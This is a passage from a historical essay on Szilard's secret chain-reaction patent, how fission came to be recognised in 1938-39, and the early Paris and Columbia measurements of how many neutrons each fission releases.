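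The patent examiner found the discussion unclear. In a letter of April 1935, the patent draughtsman Bowstead (1935) passed on the examiner's questions. The examiner asked how neutrons could emerge in large numbers from a surface where their density was supposed to be zero. The outward flow depends on how steeply the density falls towards the surface, so it can be large even where the density is close to zero. The examiner also wanted explanations of "neutrino" and of the abbreviation for a million electronvolts.

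More seriously, the equation has no term for neutrons that nuclei absorb without producing more. Szilard in effect assumed that k∞ was above one, and in 1940 physicists still did not know whether that was true of natural uranium. He could use his theory to calculate a critical size from an element's properties, but not to find out whether any element had the right properties.

### The search and the secret patent

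The obvious next step was to test all 92 elements. Szilard thought this would be boring and planned to hire someone to do it. He asked the chemist and Zionist leader Chaim Weizmann for £2,000, about $10,000 at the time. Weizmann consulted Michael Polanyi, who ran the chemistry department at Manchester and thought the experiment ought to be done. Szilard heard nothing more until late 1945, when Weizmann told him he had tried and failed to raise the money.

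Because he had read Wells, Szilard did not want the chain-reaction patent to become public, and he could keep it secret only by assigning it to the government. The historian Alex Wellerstein told Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014), that Szilard also hoped military scrutiny of the patent would lead officials to pay for research.

The army turned down Szilard's patent. On 27 September 1935 he explained his ideas to the Director of Radiological Research at Woolwich. The War Office's director of artillery, Coombes (1935), replied, confirming the department's earlier view that there was no reason for secrecy. The Admiralty accepted the patent in February 1936, according to Nuclear Weapon Archive, and it stayed secret until 1949.

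Szilard's last candidate was indium. When neutrons bombarded it, it seemed to form more radioactive isotopes than it should have, and he wondered whether the neutrons were splitting it. In 1938 he spent two weeks on experiments in Rochester, New York, and found he could explain everything without supposing that indium split. He gave up on the chain reaction, and on 21 December he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent because he could not make the process work. Hahn and Strassmann found barium in their uranium that same month.

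In *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard says that he learned of fission before the letter reached London. Here too, he may have remembered a better story than what happened. He heard the news in January from the physicist Eugene Wigner in Princeton. Bohr, who brought it across the Atlantic, did not land in New York until 16 January, nearly four weeks after the date on the letter. Szilard certainly cabled the Admiralty on 26 January 1939 to cancel the withdrawal.

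### Was it reasonable to dismiss him?

Szilard was asking people to assume a nuclear process that nobody had observed, and no experiment supported his guesses about how it might work. Wellerstein says that he had "the germ of a good idea" among many wrong ones, and that people perhaps accurately took him for "kind of a crank". On this view, Szilard's patent looks visionary only to a reader who already knows about fission and overlooks the double neutrons.

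A reader who had researched the patent's history disputed this with Wellerstein in an online discussion. He pointed out that the physicists who dismissed Szilard had not read his applications, so mistakes in them cannot have been the reason. He said they dismissed him because they did not believe in atomic energy. He also argued that inventors word patents broadly to keep competitors out, which explains some of what Wellerstein took for confusion. He attributed the beryllium error to the people who had measured the masses, and added that Szilard had correctly named uranium. Wellerstein replied that this was a coincidence, because Szilard's reason for naming it did not show that a nucleus can split.

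Wellerstein has the stronger argument about uranium, given how little Szilard did with it. A later official opinion also supports Wellerstein on the patent as a whole. Perrin (1949), of the atomic energy division at the Ministry of Supply, told Szilard that the secret application relied on isotopes for which there was still no evidence, and that it would be legally invalid. Perrin was not neutral, because his ministry might have had to pay for a valid patent, but his opinion still makes it hard to accept Nuclear Weapon Archive's description of Szilard as the "legally recognized inventor of the atomic bomb". It is easier to defend crediting Szilard with the ideas of a chain reaction and a critical mass, as his biographer does in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William Lanouette's Interview*.

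Szilard mostly gave other physicists the general idea, which was correct, and asked them to look for an element that fitted it. They had reason to doubt that such an element existed, but the search might still have been a good use of £2,000. Once Szilard had the equipment in 1939, he and a colleague took only an afternoon to detect neutrons coming from uranium. A search of all 92 elements would have reached uranium eventually, although Wellerstein, who does not rate Szilard highly as an experimenter, is unsure what Szilard would have achieved with the money.

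### What the idea was worth without a mechanism

Szilard's loss of confidence in 1938 is harder to justify than other people's doubts. He had ruled out only two of the 92 elements. Someone who saw a 50 per cent chance that a suitable element existed, and had no reason to favour any of them, should have lowered that to about 49 per cent after the two failures. Szilard had reasons for suspecting beryllium and indium, so ruling them out must have counted for more than that. Laboratories had also been bombarding elements with neutrons for four years without reporting a chain reaction, but this was weak evidence that no element emitted extra neutrons, because most of them were looking for radioactivity in the target. Fermi's group had irradiated uranium as early as 1934 without noticing that it split.

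The idea became useful when Szilard heard about fission. Heavy nuclei contain proportionally more neutrons than medium-sized ones, so he saw at once that the two fragments of a uranium nucleus would have excess neutrons and should emit some. He said to himself, "H.G. Wells, here we come!" He already knew what to measure, and he had a block of beryllium in England that could supply the slow neutrons for the test.

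However, five years of thinking about the problem gave Szilard only a short lead. Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris each thought of the same possibility independently within weeks. Once fission provided a mechanism, good nuclear physicists could work out the general idea. Szilard differed from them more in how he responded, because he had been worrying about bombs since 1934. Before anyone had detected extra neutrons, he was asking colleagues to keep the result secret if they found any.

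## How was fission found, and how fast did physicists change their minds?

Enrico Fermi's group in Rome split uranium nuclei in the spring of 1934 but concluded that it had made elements heavier than uranium. Researchers in Berlin and Paris built on that mistake until December 1938, when Hahn and Strassmann found barium in irradiated uranium. Within days of hearing the news, most nuclear physicists accepted that uranium splits, but they disagreed from the start about whether it could sustain a chain reaction.

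### Why Rome reported new elements

Fermi's group was bombarding one element after another with neutrons to see which became radioactive. The products that were active enough to analyse all emitted electrons, and in *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* (1934) Fermi explained why. A nucleus that absorbs a neutron has an excess of neutrons. It usually becomes stable by turning a neutron into a proton and emitting an electron, a process called beta decay. The extra proton makes the atom the next element in the periodic table. Uranium, with 92 protons, was the heaviest element known, so the same process should turn it into a new one, element 93.

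The reasoning was correct, because uranium-238 does capture neutrons and become element 93, now called neptunium. But uranium-235 was undergoing fission in the same samples and producing dozens of other radioactive substances.

In *The Discovery of Nuclear Fission* (1989), Emilio Segrè, a member of the group, describes how the chemistry misled them. They expected element 93 to behave like rhenium, element 75, and they extracted a substance that did. It was probably technetium, element 43, which fission produces in abundance and which closely resembles rhenium. Nobody could have recognised it then, because Segrè and a colleague did not identify technetium until 1937. Element 93, now called neptunium, actually behaves like the rare earths, a possibility that the chemist Aristid von Grosse raised in 1934.

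The group checked the elements between lead and uranium and showed that none of them produced the activity. It went no further down the periodic table because physicists had good reason to think nuclei could not shed large pieces. A charged piece leaving a nucleus has to cross an energy barrier, because nuclear forces pull it back until it is clear of the surface and electrical repulsion can drive it away. Alpha particles sometimes get through by a quantum effect called tunnelling, but the chance of this falls so steeply with the piece's mass and charge that a large fragment should practically never escape.

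### Ida Noddack's objection

The German chemist Ida Noddack criticised the Rome group's chemistry in September 1934. She wrote that it was "conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (translation quoted in Ptak 2012). These fragments would be isotopes of known elements, but not of uranium's neighbours. The Rome group had stopped its search at lead, so it could not rule this out.

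According to Segrè, the groups in Rome, Berlin and Paris all knew Noddack's article, and any of them could easily have discovered fission in 1935 if they had grasped its importance. He finds it equally astounding that Noddack did not do the experiment herself. She had found a real gap in the evidence, but she had not explained how a nucleus could break up in this way, and the theory of the barrier seemed to show that it couldn't. It was reasonable to think her suggestion unlikely, but less reasonable to leave it untested, since a chemist needed only to compare the new substances with some lighter elements.

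Physicists also came close to seeing the fragments directly. The Rome group irradiated uranium with slow neutrons in front of an ionization chamber, which registers the electric charge that a passing particle frees in a gas. The group was looking for unusually energetic alpha particles, so it covered the uranium with aluminium foil to block the ordinary ones. The foil also blocked the fission fragments. Gottfried von Droste made the same mistake in Berlin. Segrè, a member of the Rome group, was told that Paul Scherrer's group in Zurich saw the huge electrical pulses from the fragments but blamed a faulty detector. He is not sure that his own group would have understood the pulses either.

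### Too many elements in Berlin

Otto Hahn and the physicist Lise Meitner took up the uranium problem in Berlin, and the chemist Fritz Strassmann joined them. Meitner's nephew, Otto Frisch, recalled in Frisch and Wheeler's *The Discovery of Fission* (1967) that their interest began with another error. Von Grosse had suggested that one of Fermi's substances was protactinium, an element Hahn and Meitner regarded as their own. They soon proved him wrong, but by then they had noticed too many other oddities to stop.

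By 1938 they had arranged the substances into three parallel series of elements beyond uranium. At least two of the series seemed to start from the same isotope. To explain this, they had to suppose that nuclei with the same numbers of protons and neutrons could exist in different forms, called isomers, and that the difference persisted through successive decays. The series were also suspiciously long. Some included four or five beta decays in a row, while known elements in that part of the periodic table never underwent more than two.

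Fission accounts for both puzzles. It produces many different fragments, which explains the number of series, and each fragment has so many excess neutrons that it decays several times. Yet neither puzzle led anyone in Berlin to abandon the theory, because chemists assumed it when identifying elements, so their evidence could hardly contradict it. *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (Meitner and Frisch, 1939) describes how chemists assigned a substance that behaved like osmium to element 94, which they expected to resemble osmium. They did not consider osmium itself, element 76, or the similar ruthenium, element 44.

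In Paris, Irène Joliot-Curie and Pavel Savitch concentrated on a product with a half-life of 3.5 hours. They compared it first with thorium, then with actinium, and by the summer of 1938 had found that it behaved chemically like lanthanum, element 57. It was lanthanum, produced by fission, but they thought they could partly separate it from lanthanum by repeated crystallisation, so they did not conclude that it was lanthanum. Segrè suspects that their sample also contained yttrium, another fission product, and that they were separating yttrium from lanthanum. Hahn thought the Paris chemistry was wrong and decided to repeat some of it.

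### Barium

When Hahn and Strassmann did so, they found several substances that they took for isotopes of radium, element 88. This was hard to explain, because uranium would have to emit two alpha particles to become radium, and nobody had clear evidence that it did.

To extract a trace of radium from a solution, chemists added barium, which behaves similarly and carries the radium with it. They then separated the two by crystallisation. In December 1938 Hahn and Strassmann found that their "radium" would not separate from the barium. A known isotope of radium separated readily in the same procedure, which showed that the method worked and that the substance had to be barium, element 56.

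The standard procedure for radium therefore required them to make the comparison with a lighter element that Noddack had called for. They also had more reason than the Paris group to trust the result, because Hahn had been separating radioactive elements since 1904.

Hahn wrote to Meitner on 19 December. She had fled Germany in July, after the annexation of Austria stripped her of the protection of her Austrian citizenship. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, she replied that the result seemed impossible but that they should keep an open mind. Hahn and Strassmann were still hesitant in their paper dated 22 December, *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (1939). They wrote that as chemists they should call the substance barium instead of radium, but that as nuclear chemists they could not yet contradict all previous experience of nuclear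 physics. They acknowledged that "a series of unusual coincidences" might have misled them. They also observed that the mass numbers of barium and element 43 could add up to 239, the mass number of uranium-238 after it absorbs a neutron. Even after accepting barium, Hahn for a while left open the possibility that some of the other substances were elements beyond uranium.

### Why a slow neutron can split uranium

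Frisch visited Meitner in the Swedish town of Kungälv at Christmas and found her at breakfast, brooding over Hahn's letter. He was sceptical, but she insisted that Hahn was too good a chemist to have made such a mistake, and they went for a walk in the snow to think it over. *An Act of Creation* (Stuewer 2013) reconstructs their conversation from Frisch's recollections and gives 24 December as the probable date.

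They started from the idea that a nucleus resembles a drop of liquid. Its particles attract their neighbours, which produces a surface tension that pulls the nucleus into a sphere. Its protons repel one another, which tends to stretch it. In a nucleus with Z protons and mass number A, the surface energy grows as A^(2/3) and the electrical energy as Z²/A^(1/3). The ratio of electrical to surface energy therefore grows as Z²/A, which is about 23 for barium and 36 for uranium.

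Frisch estimated that the electric charge would cancel the surface tension in a nucleus with about 100 protons. Uranium, with 92, would be only just stable. If it absorbed a neutron, the added energy might make it wobble, stretch, form a waist and divide in two. Because the whole nucleus would deform, no large fragment would have to tunnel out of it. This answered the objection that had kept physicists from considering light elements since 1934.

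Meitner and Frisch then estimated the energy in two ways. One was to calculate how strongly the two halves would repel each other at the moment they separated. For two charged spheres whose centres are d femtometres (10⁻¹⁵ metres) apart, the energy in millions of electronvolts is

E = 1.44 × Z₁ × Z₂ ÷ d

Two halves of a uranium nucleus, with 46 protons each and their centres 15 femtometres apart, would repel each other and gain about 200 million electronvolts of kinetic energy (1.44 × 46 × 46 ÷ 15).

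The other was to compare masses. A nucleus weighs less than its separate particles, and the missing mass measures how tightly it is bound. Meitner knew the measured values almost by heart. In modern figures, each particle in uranium is bound by about 7.6 million electronvolts on average, and each particle in a nucleus half that size by about 8.5 million. Splitting a nucleus of 236 particles in half therefore releases about 236 × 0.9 million electronvolts, again about 200 million.

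The two estimates draw on different measurements, one on the size and charge of nuclei and the other on their masses. If the masses had yielded only 100 million electronvolts, the two halves at the point of separation would have needed about 100 million more than the original nucleus could supply. A slow neutron adds only a few million, so fission would have required tunnelling, which is extremely rare for such heavy pieces. Both figures were rough, but their agreement showed that splitting needed no new physics, though it did not prove that uranium splits.

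Most of the theory was several years old. George Gamow had proposed the liquid-drop model of the nucleus in 1928, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had used it in 1935 to calculate how tightly nuclei are bound. Stuewer argues that physicists in Berlin used the model to study masses, while those in Copenhagen used it to study how nuclei vibrate and lose energy. Meitner knew the Berlin work and Frisch knew the Copenhagen work, which helps explain why they solved the problem in a few days. They did so only after Hahn's letter arrived because until then nobody had known that there was a division to explain.

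### "What fools we have been"

Frisch returned to Copenhagen and on 3 January told Niels Bohr, who struck his forehead. According to Frisch's 1967 account, Bohr said, "Oh, what fools we have been! We ought to have seen that before." In the version the Nuclear Museum reproduces, Bohr said "idiots" instead of "fools" and added that they could have foreseen it all. Both versions come from Frisch's memory. Frisch also remembered catching Bohr just as he was leaving for America, but Bohr did not sail until 7 January, and Stuewer says they discussed the idea over four days.

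The exact words may therefore be unreliable, but Bohr's rapid conversion is well supported. In Bohr (1939), *Disintegration of Heavy Nuclei*, a letter to *Nature* printed on 25 February, he called the discovery one of "extreme importance" and commented on how it worked. Bohr had the most to revise, since in 1936 he had imagined that exploding a nucleus would take an impact of about a thousand million electronvolts and would send particles out in all directions. Stuewer adds that Bohr tended to think of the vibrating nucleus as an elastic solid and had not appreciated how closely attraction and repulsion balance in uranium.

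Meitner had also made up her mind by 3 January, when she told Hahn that she was "fairly certain now that you really have a splitting towards barium". George Placzek, a physicist visiting Copenhagen, was harder to convince. Heavy nuclei already underwent alpha decay, and he found it suspicious that they should also split. He compared this to a man being killed by a car and the autopsy revealing a fatal tumour. He encouraged Frisch to look for the fragments.

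Frisch did so on 13 January. *Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (1939) describes his ionization chamber, which was lined with uranium and set to count only very large pulses. With a neutron source one centimetre away, it recorded about 15 a minute. It recorded none in several hours of checks with either the source or the uranium removed. Many small pulses arriving together could have looked like a large one, so Frisch also varied the strength of the source. The count rose in proportion to the source's strength, whereas coincidences would have increased faster.

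### Oppenheimer changes his mind

Léon Rosenfeld, who had crossed the Atlantic with Bohr, told a physics club at Princeton about fission on the evening of 16 January. Barschall (1987), in *Reminiscences of the Early Days of Fission*, recalls being in the audience. A team at Columbia University detected the pulses from fission fragments on 25 January, and Bohr and Fermi announced the discovery at a conference in Washington the next day. By 28 January laboratories in Washington and Baltimore had confirmed it. Confirmation came quickly in large part because the fragments produced more than ten times the ionization of any particle previously known, and laboratories already had the equipment to detect them.

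No one had told the physicists at Berkeley about fission. One of them, Luis Alvarez, read the news in the *San Francisco Chronicle* while having his hair cut, and left before the barber had finished. He told the theorist Robert Oppenheimer, who claimed to prove that fission was impossible, using arguments about energy barriers. A few hours later Alvarez showed him the pulses from fission on an oscilloscope. Within minutes Oppenheimer suggested that fission should also release neutrons, and he was soon talking about power and bombs.

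Badash and colleagues take this story from an interview Alvarez gave in 1967 and a letter he wrote in 1984, so the "few hours" and "minutes" are approximate. A letter from the time supports the story's outcome. On 5 February, Oppenheimer wrote to the physicist George Uhlenbeck that a ten-centimetre cube of uranium deuteride (a compound of uranium and heavy hydrogen) "might very well blow itself to hell".

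Oppenheimer's proof appears to have rested on the same kind of argument that had made Noddack's suggestion look impossible. That argument applied to a piece of the nucleus escaping through a barrier, but uranium was splitting in another way. He could drop his proof so quickly because he saw directly what it had ruled out. Researchers in Berlin and Paris had worked for years from indirect evidence, which they could always explain by adding another isomer.

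### Who thought of a chain reaction?

Physicists could accept fission and still doubt that a chain reaction was possible, because nobody yet knew whether fission released neutrons. Notes and letters from those weeks show that several people immediately saw that it might be possible. These documents are better evidence than later recollections, which may be influenced by what people afterwards learned about the bomb.

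John Dunning, who led the experiment at Columbia, wrote in his notebook on the night of 25 January, "Here is real atomic energy!" The next day he noted that secondary neutrons were "highly important", since they would make a self-perpetuating reaction possible. He added that since 1932–35 he had considered such a reaction a main hope for releasing atomic energy. If that was true, Szilard and Landau had not been the only ones to consider the idea, though Dunning wrote this down only after fission had made it look promising. On 27 January, the day after Bohr and Fermi announced fission in Washington, he recorded that the group had agreed to keep the matter "rigorously quiet" because of its international implications.

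Szilard wrote to Lewis Strauss on the day of Dunning's first entry. He reported that the physics department at Princeton was "like a stirred-up ant heap", but that the people he had spoken to there did not seem to have noticed the discovery's other possible implications. He expected nuclear power to cost too much to be exciting. He thought the more important possibilities were the large-scale production of energy and radioactive elements and, "unfortunately also perhaps", atomic bombs.

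Szilard may have underestimated his colleagues. Eugene Wigner, who had told him the news in Princeton, said some forty years later that physicists there had immediately recognised that it could mean "very good things and very bad things". Szilard's letter is better evidence than Wigner's recollection of what Szilard heard people discuss, but it is not evidence of what they were thinking. In any case, his description did not fit Columbia, where Dunning wrote about secondary neutrons the next day.

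In 1933, Ernest Lawrence had hoped to release atomic energy by aiming particles at nuclei more accurately. In early February 1939, he wrote to at least half a dozen colleagues that Alvarez was looking for neutrons from fission "for obvious reasons". Lawrence thought useful nuclear energy might not be so far off after all.

Other physicists missed the idea or rejected it. Frisch recalled that he had not considered whether fission might release neutrons. When Christian Møller, a colleague in Copenhagen, suggested a chain reaction, Frisch answered that uranium ore would not exist if one were possible, because the deposits would have reacted long ago. Rutherford had used much the same argument to reassure a friend in 1922.

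Frisch took the survival of uranium ore as evidence that nobody could start a chain reaction on purpose, but it was good evidence only that one would not start by accident. The value of k depends on the whole assembly, and the ore's survival shows only that k is below one in uranium mixed with rock. The Chicago pile used uranium with the same natural mixture of isotopes and still reached a k above one, because its builders had purified the materials and chosen their arrangement.

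Charles Lauritsen and William Fowler, at the California Institute of Technology, heard about fission from Oppenheimer, who also taught there. No one at the institute pursued it. Lauritsen and Fowler were studying reactions in light elements, and Fowler later said that they thought of fission as a scientific problem and did not consider its applications. They do not seem to have asked themselves how likely a chain reaction was, so their lack of interest is poor evidence that they thought it unlikely. Robert Serber's colleagues at the University of Illinois learned of fission from a letter in which Oppenheimer mentioned explosives, and they did investigate it.

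Journalists were divided too. The *New York Times* suggested on 3 February that Rutherford and Millikan might have been wrong about atomic energy. *Science News Letter*, a magazine for lay readers, reported on 11 February that producing the neutrons still took more energy than fission released. This was Rutherford's old calculation with neutrons in place of protons, and it left out the chain reaction the optimists had in mind.

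### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard went back to New York from Princeton with a fever and spent a week or more in bed. When he recovered, Rabi, at Columbia, told him that Fermi had also thought of a chain reaction and had talked about it in Washington. Szilard asked Rabi to tell Fermi that they ought to keep such things secret, because fission very likely released neutrons and this might lead to bombs. A few days later Rabi told Szilard that Fermi had said "Nuts!" in response.

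Neither Szilard nor Rabi knew why, so they went to Fermi's office to ask. As Szilard told it, Fermi said there was a "remote possibility" that fission released neutrons and that a chain reaction could then be made. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi answered that ten per cent was "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die of it". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him a ten per cent chance of dying, he would get excited about it.

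Badash and colleagues present Fermi's "Nuts!" as his reply to a proposal for self-censorship, which they date to around 1 February. Szilard's recollections, which they cite, also describe the proposal as a request for secrecy, although in his account Rabi took it to Fermi, whereas Badash and colleagues have Szilard approaching Fermi himself. When asked to explain his reply, Fermi said that he thought a chain reaction unlikely. "Nuts!" is therefore evidence of how Fermi felt about secrecy, and only his ten per cent estimate is evidence of how likely he thought a chain reaction was.

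Even that figure calls for caution, because Szilard recalled it many years later and Fermi had given it off the cuff, in answer to a challenge. It is also unclear whether Fermi meant the chance that fission releases any neutrons, or the smaller chance that it releases neutrons and somebody can then build a chain reaction. Within weeks, experiments in Paris and New York detected the neutrons, but it was still an open question whether anyone could build a chain reaction.

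Szilard thought the conversation exposed a lasting difference between them. Both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down an unproven possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would work and taking precautions. Fermi was guarding against the usual scientific error of claiming too much, and he did not want to give up open publication for something that would probably come to nothing. Szilard was more concerned about being unprepared if the unlikely happened.

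They could have agreed on the ten per cent and still disagreed about what to do. If a precaution has a drawback D and would prevent a harm H that has a probability p, it is worth taking when p × H is greater than D. At ten per cent, the harm need only be more than ten times the drawback. This is why Rabi's comparison with pneumonia is a good reply to Fermi's use of the word "remote". It is weaker as a defence of secrecy, because the calculation assumes that the precaution will work. Secrecy might not have worked, since Fermi had already discussed the idea at a conference, and any laboratory with uranium and a neutron source could look for the neutrons.

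On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to propose that physicists in Britain, France and America discuss the matter only in private. He also cabled Oxford for his block of beryllium, while Fermi set up his own experiment at Columbia.

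## How many neutrons does a fission release, and how was that measured?

By the middle of March 1939 three teams, one in Paris and two at Columbia, had detected neutrons from fission but still had to find out how many each fission released. The average number, ν, had become the most important unknown in the subject, because if it is less than one, a chain reaction dies out however much uranium there is and however pure it is. Estimates published that year ran from about 2 to 3.5, and the modern figure is 2.42. The most useful experiment of 1939 compared the neutrons that uranium releases with the neutrons it absorbs, without measuring ν itself.

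### Why the fragments should emit neutrons

Physicists expected fission to release extra neutrons because the fragments of a uranium nucleus initially have too many to be stable. Tokutaro Hagiwara, in *Liberation of Fast Neutrons in the Nuclear Explosion of Uranium*, a paper he submitted in Kyoto in October 1939, used the example of uranium splitting into barium and krypton. Uranium-238 and the neutron it absorbs contain 239 protons and neutrons. The heaviest stable isotopes of barium and krypton contain 138 and 86, or 224 together, which leaves a surplus of about 15 neutrons.

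Fission need not release all 15 surplus neutrons, because a fragment can also reduce its surplus by beta decay, which frees no neutrons. The long series of beta decays that had puzzled Hahn and Meitner showed that at least part of the surplus was removed this way. Nobody could yet calculate how much was left to be released as neutrons, so ν might have been anything from zero to several.

Szilard and Zinn (1939), in *Instantaneous Emission of Fast Neutrons in the Interaction of Slow Neutrons*, suggested that fission might release neutrons at once, perhaps more than one per fission, because the fragments probably start out with a great deal of excess energy. Fermi had suggested that some neutrons might also be delayed, and Richard Roberts and his colleagues in Washington soon found some, with a period of about 12 seconds.

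### Two experiments in Paris

Experimenters split uranium by bombarding it with neutrons, so the neutrons released by fission were hard to distinguish from the ones they had supplied. Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who signed his papers Joliot, tried to count the extra neutrons in January and failed. He then formed a team to look for them and measure their energy, as Europhysics News (2009) recounts. The team included Hans von Halban, who had learned to work with slow neutrons alongside Frisch in Copenhagen, and Lew Kowarski, a chemical engineer who had spent years working half-days for a gas-pipe maker and was still Joliot-Curie's part-time secretary.

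Kowarski described their plans in a 1964 interview, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Lew Kowarski's Interview*. Halban wanted to add uranium to a tank of water and see whether the total number of neutrons went up. Kowarski thought the difference would be hard to see, and proposed identifying the new neutrons by their energy instead. If only slow neutrons went into the uranium, any fast ones that came out had to be new. The team did both experiments. As Kowarski remembered it, Halban's produced a result eight days before Fermi's, and his own eight days after Fermi's.

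Halban's method depends on the fact that neutrons in a large enough tank have nowhere to go. The water slows them and eventually absorbs them, so the number of slow neutrons in the water shows how many there were to absorb. The experimenters put a source at the centre and measured the density of slow neutrons, ρ, at various distances r. A thin shell of water at distance r has a volume proportional to r², so

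total slow neutrons ∝ ∫ r² ρ(r) dr

They then repeated the measurement with uranium dissolved in the water. Uranium absorbs neutrons, so the number of neutrons in the water should fall unless the uranium releases more than it absorbs.

In March, von Halban, Joliot and Kowarski (1939) announced in *Liberation of Neutrons in the Nuclear Explosion of Uranium* that fission releases neutrons. In a second letter to *Nature* in April, they reported that the neutron total was about five per cent higher with uranium in the tank. From this they calculated that ν, the average number of neutrons released per fission, was 3.5 ± 0.7.

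An increase of five per cent is a small difference between two large totals. The Paris team had also calculated each total from readings along a single radius, assuming that neutrons spread equally in every direction. Fermi, Szilard and their colleague Herbert Anderson later remarked that even slight departures from that symmetry could give a misleading result.

### Two experiments in New York

At Columbia, Anderson, Fermi and Hanstein (1939) used a water tank too. Fermi started with a strong source of fast neutrons, and the experiment did not work well at first. Fast neutrons complicate the measurement because they can add to the neutron count by knocking neutrons out of nuclei without splitting them. In *America 1938 through November 1940*, Szilard recalls that Fermi then borrowed the source Szilard and Zinn were using and was able to detect the neutrons from uranium.

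Szilard's source was his block of beryllium from England, with radium inside it. Its neutrons were too slow to cause that problem. Szilard had no radium, so he borrowed $2,000 from the inventor Benjamin Liebowitz and rented a gram. Walter Zinn, a physicist at City College, had already built suitable detectors, and he and Szilard tried the experiment on 3 March 1939.

They had arrived independently at Kowarski's idea. A block of paraffin wax slowed the source's neutrons still further before they reached a box holding 2,300 grams of uranium oxide. The detector was a chamber of helium gas, which gave an electrical pulse when a fast neutron struck a helium nucleus hard enough. They could slide a sheet of cadmium, which absorbs slow neutrons but lets fast ones through, between the wax and the uranium. They counted 5 pulses a minute with the cadmium in place and about 50 without it. They also ran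 a check with lead in place of the uranium. About 45 pulses a minute therefore came from fast neutrons that the uranium emitted when slow ones struck it.

A tenfold change is much easier to believe than a five per cent change, so this was excellent evidence that the neutrons existed. Calculating ν from it was harder, because Szilard and Zinn also needed to know how many fissions were taking place and what share of the neutrons the chamber detected.

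For the fissions, they replaced the helium chamber with one that had a uranium oxide lining of 25 square centimetres. It recorded 45 fissions a minute. Fragments can escape only from the top 0.005 grams or so of each square centimetre, so these fissions had occurred in about 0.13 grams of oxide. In the whole box there would be

45 × 2,300 ÷ 0.13 ≈ 800,000 fissions a minute

The helium chamber had given one pulse for roughly every 18,000 fissions. Szilard and Zinn used the chamber's size and position, its gas pressure and the cross section of helium to estimate what share of the neutrons it detected, and concluded that each fission released about two neutrons. They called this "only a rough estimate". The cross section of helium varies considerably for neutrons of around a million electronvolts, and they claimed only that the number was of the order of one per fission.

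They also looked for neutrons released after a delay. They pulled the radium out of the beryllium fifty times and watched the screen for 15 seconds each time. In more than 12 minutes of watching, they saw two pulses, compared with the 500 or more that would have appeared with the radium in place. Nearly all the neutrons fast enough for them to detect therefore came out within a second of the fission.

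Both Columbia papers appeared on 15 April, after a dispute over whether to publish them. Zinn and Szilard then changed the gas in their chamber from helium to hydrogen, and later that year they raised their estimate to about 2.3 neutrons per fission.

### Why the Paris figure was too high

The estimates of 1939 compare with the modern figure as follows.

| Measurement | What the experimenters counted | Neutrons per fission |
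|---|---|---|
| Paris, April | Slow neutrons in water, with and without uranium | 3.5 ± 0.7 |
| Szilard and Zinn, March | Fast neutrons striking helium | about 2 |
| Zinn and Szilard, later in 1939 | Fast neutrons striking hydrogen | about 2.3 |
| Hagiwara, October | Fast neutrons, after paraffin had slowed them | 2.6 |
| Modern value | | 2.42 |

Hagiwara's figure of 2.6 is nearly right, but he probably had some luck, because his data were thin. In the better of his two arrangements he counted 2,261 neutrons in half an hour with the uranium exposed to slow neutrons and 2,155 with it shielded. Two such counts would typically differ by about 66 through chance alone, so the difference of 106 would have been weak evidence without the repeated measurements he made. He also put the energy of the new neutrons at around 10 million electronvolts. *Manhattan Project 1940s research on the prompt fission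 neutron spectrum* (2023) gives the average as about 2 million.

The Paris value of ν, the number of neutrons released per fission, was off by more than its stated error. A tank experiment measures how many neutrons uranium releases for each one it absorbs, so the team had to divide that number by the share of absorptions that cause fission to get ν. That share depends on the fission cross section, which was hard to measure and not well known in 1939.

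A rough check with modern cross sections suggests that the Paris team measured the increase in neutrons quite well, and that most of the error in their ν of 3.5 came from underestimating how often an absorbed neutron causes a fission. Their solution had about 70 hydrogen atoms for every uranium atom, and in such a mixture uranium absorbs about a quarter of the slow neutrons. To raise the total in the water by 5 for every 100 from the source, the uranium had to release about 30 neutrons for the 25 it absorbed, or 1.2 each. About 54 per cent of those absorptions cause fission, so ν is 1.2 ÷ 0.54, or 2.2. The same increase gives 3.5 only if about a third of the absorptions cause fission. This check leaves out resonance capture and neutrons that escaped from the solution.

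The error did not affect the main conclusion, because 2.4 neutrons per fission is also more than one. In May, Adler and von Halban (1939) wrote in *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* that the number was high enough to make a self-perpetuating chain "seem possible", and they could have written the same about the correct figure. But the error would have misled anyone who used 3.5 to design a reactor. With the correct fission share, a ν of 3.5 implies that uranium releases 1.9 neutrons for each one absorbed, when the correct figure is 1.3. A designer would have thought that a reactor could lose nearly half its neutrons and still keep the chain going, when it can lose less than a quarter.

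Physicists went on revising ν throughout the war. It affects criticality more than any other nuclear constant, according to *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems*. When the Manhattan Project began, nobody knew its value for uranium-235 split by fast neutrons, the case that matters in a bomb. Chadwick (2021), in *Nuclear Science for the Manhattan Project and Comparison to Today's ENDF Data*, found that uncertainties in the nuclear constants often exceeded 25 to 50 per cent at the start of the project and had often fallen below 5 to 10 per cent by 1945. New measurements raised ν and lowered the fission cross sections. Because the number of new neutrons depends on the product of the two, the early errors largely cancelled, and the first estimates of the critical mass happened to be close to the final ones.

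### More than one is not enough

A value of ν above one showed that fission can replace the neutron it uses up, but uranium also absorbs neutrons without fissioning. Since only 54 per cent of absorptions cause fission, ν has to be at least 1 ÷ 0.54, or about 1.85, for the uranium to release as many neutrons as it absorbs. The estimate of "about two" depended on an uncertain helium cross section, so the true value could have been below 1.85.

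Some of the neutrons that uranium absorbs cause no fission, and physicists could measure these absorptions separately. When uranium-238 captures a neutron without fission, it becomes uranium-239, which has a half-life of 23 minutes. In *Simple Capture of Neutrons by Uranium* (1939), Anderson and Fermi exposed uranium to slow neutrons, purified it, and counted the uranium-239 decays. Combining a capture measurement like this with ν (neutrons released per fission) and the fission cross section would give η (neutrons released per absorption), but the result would include the errors in all three.

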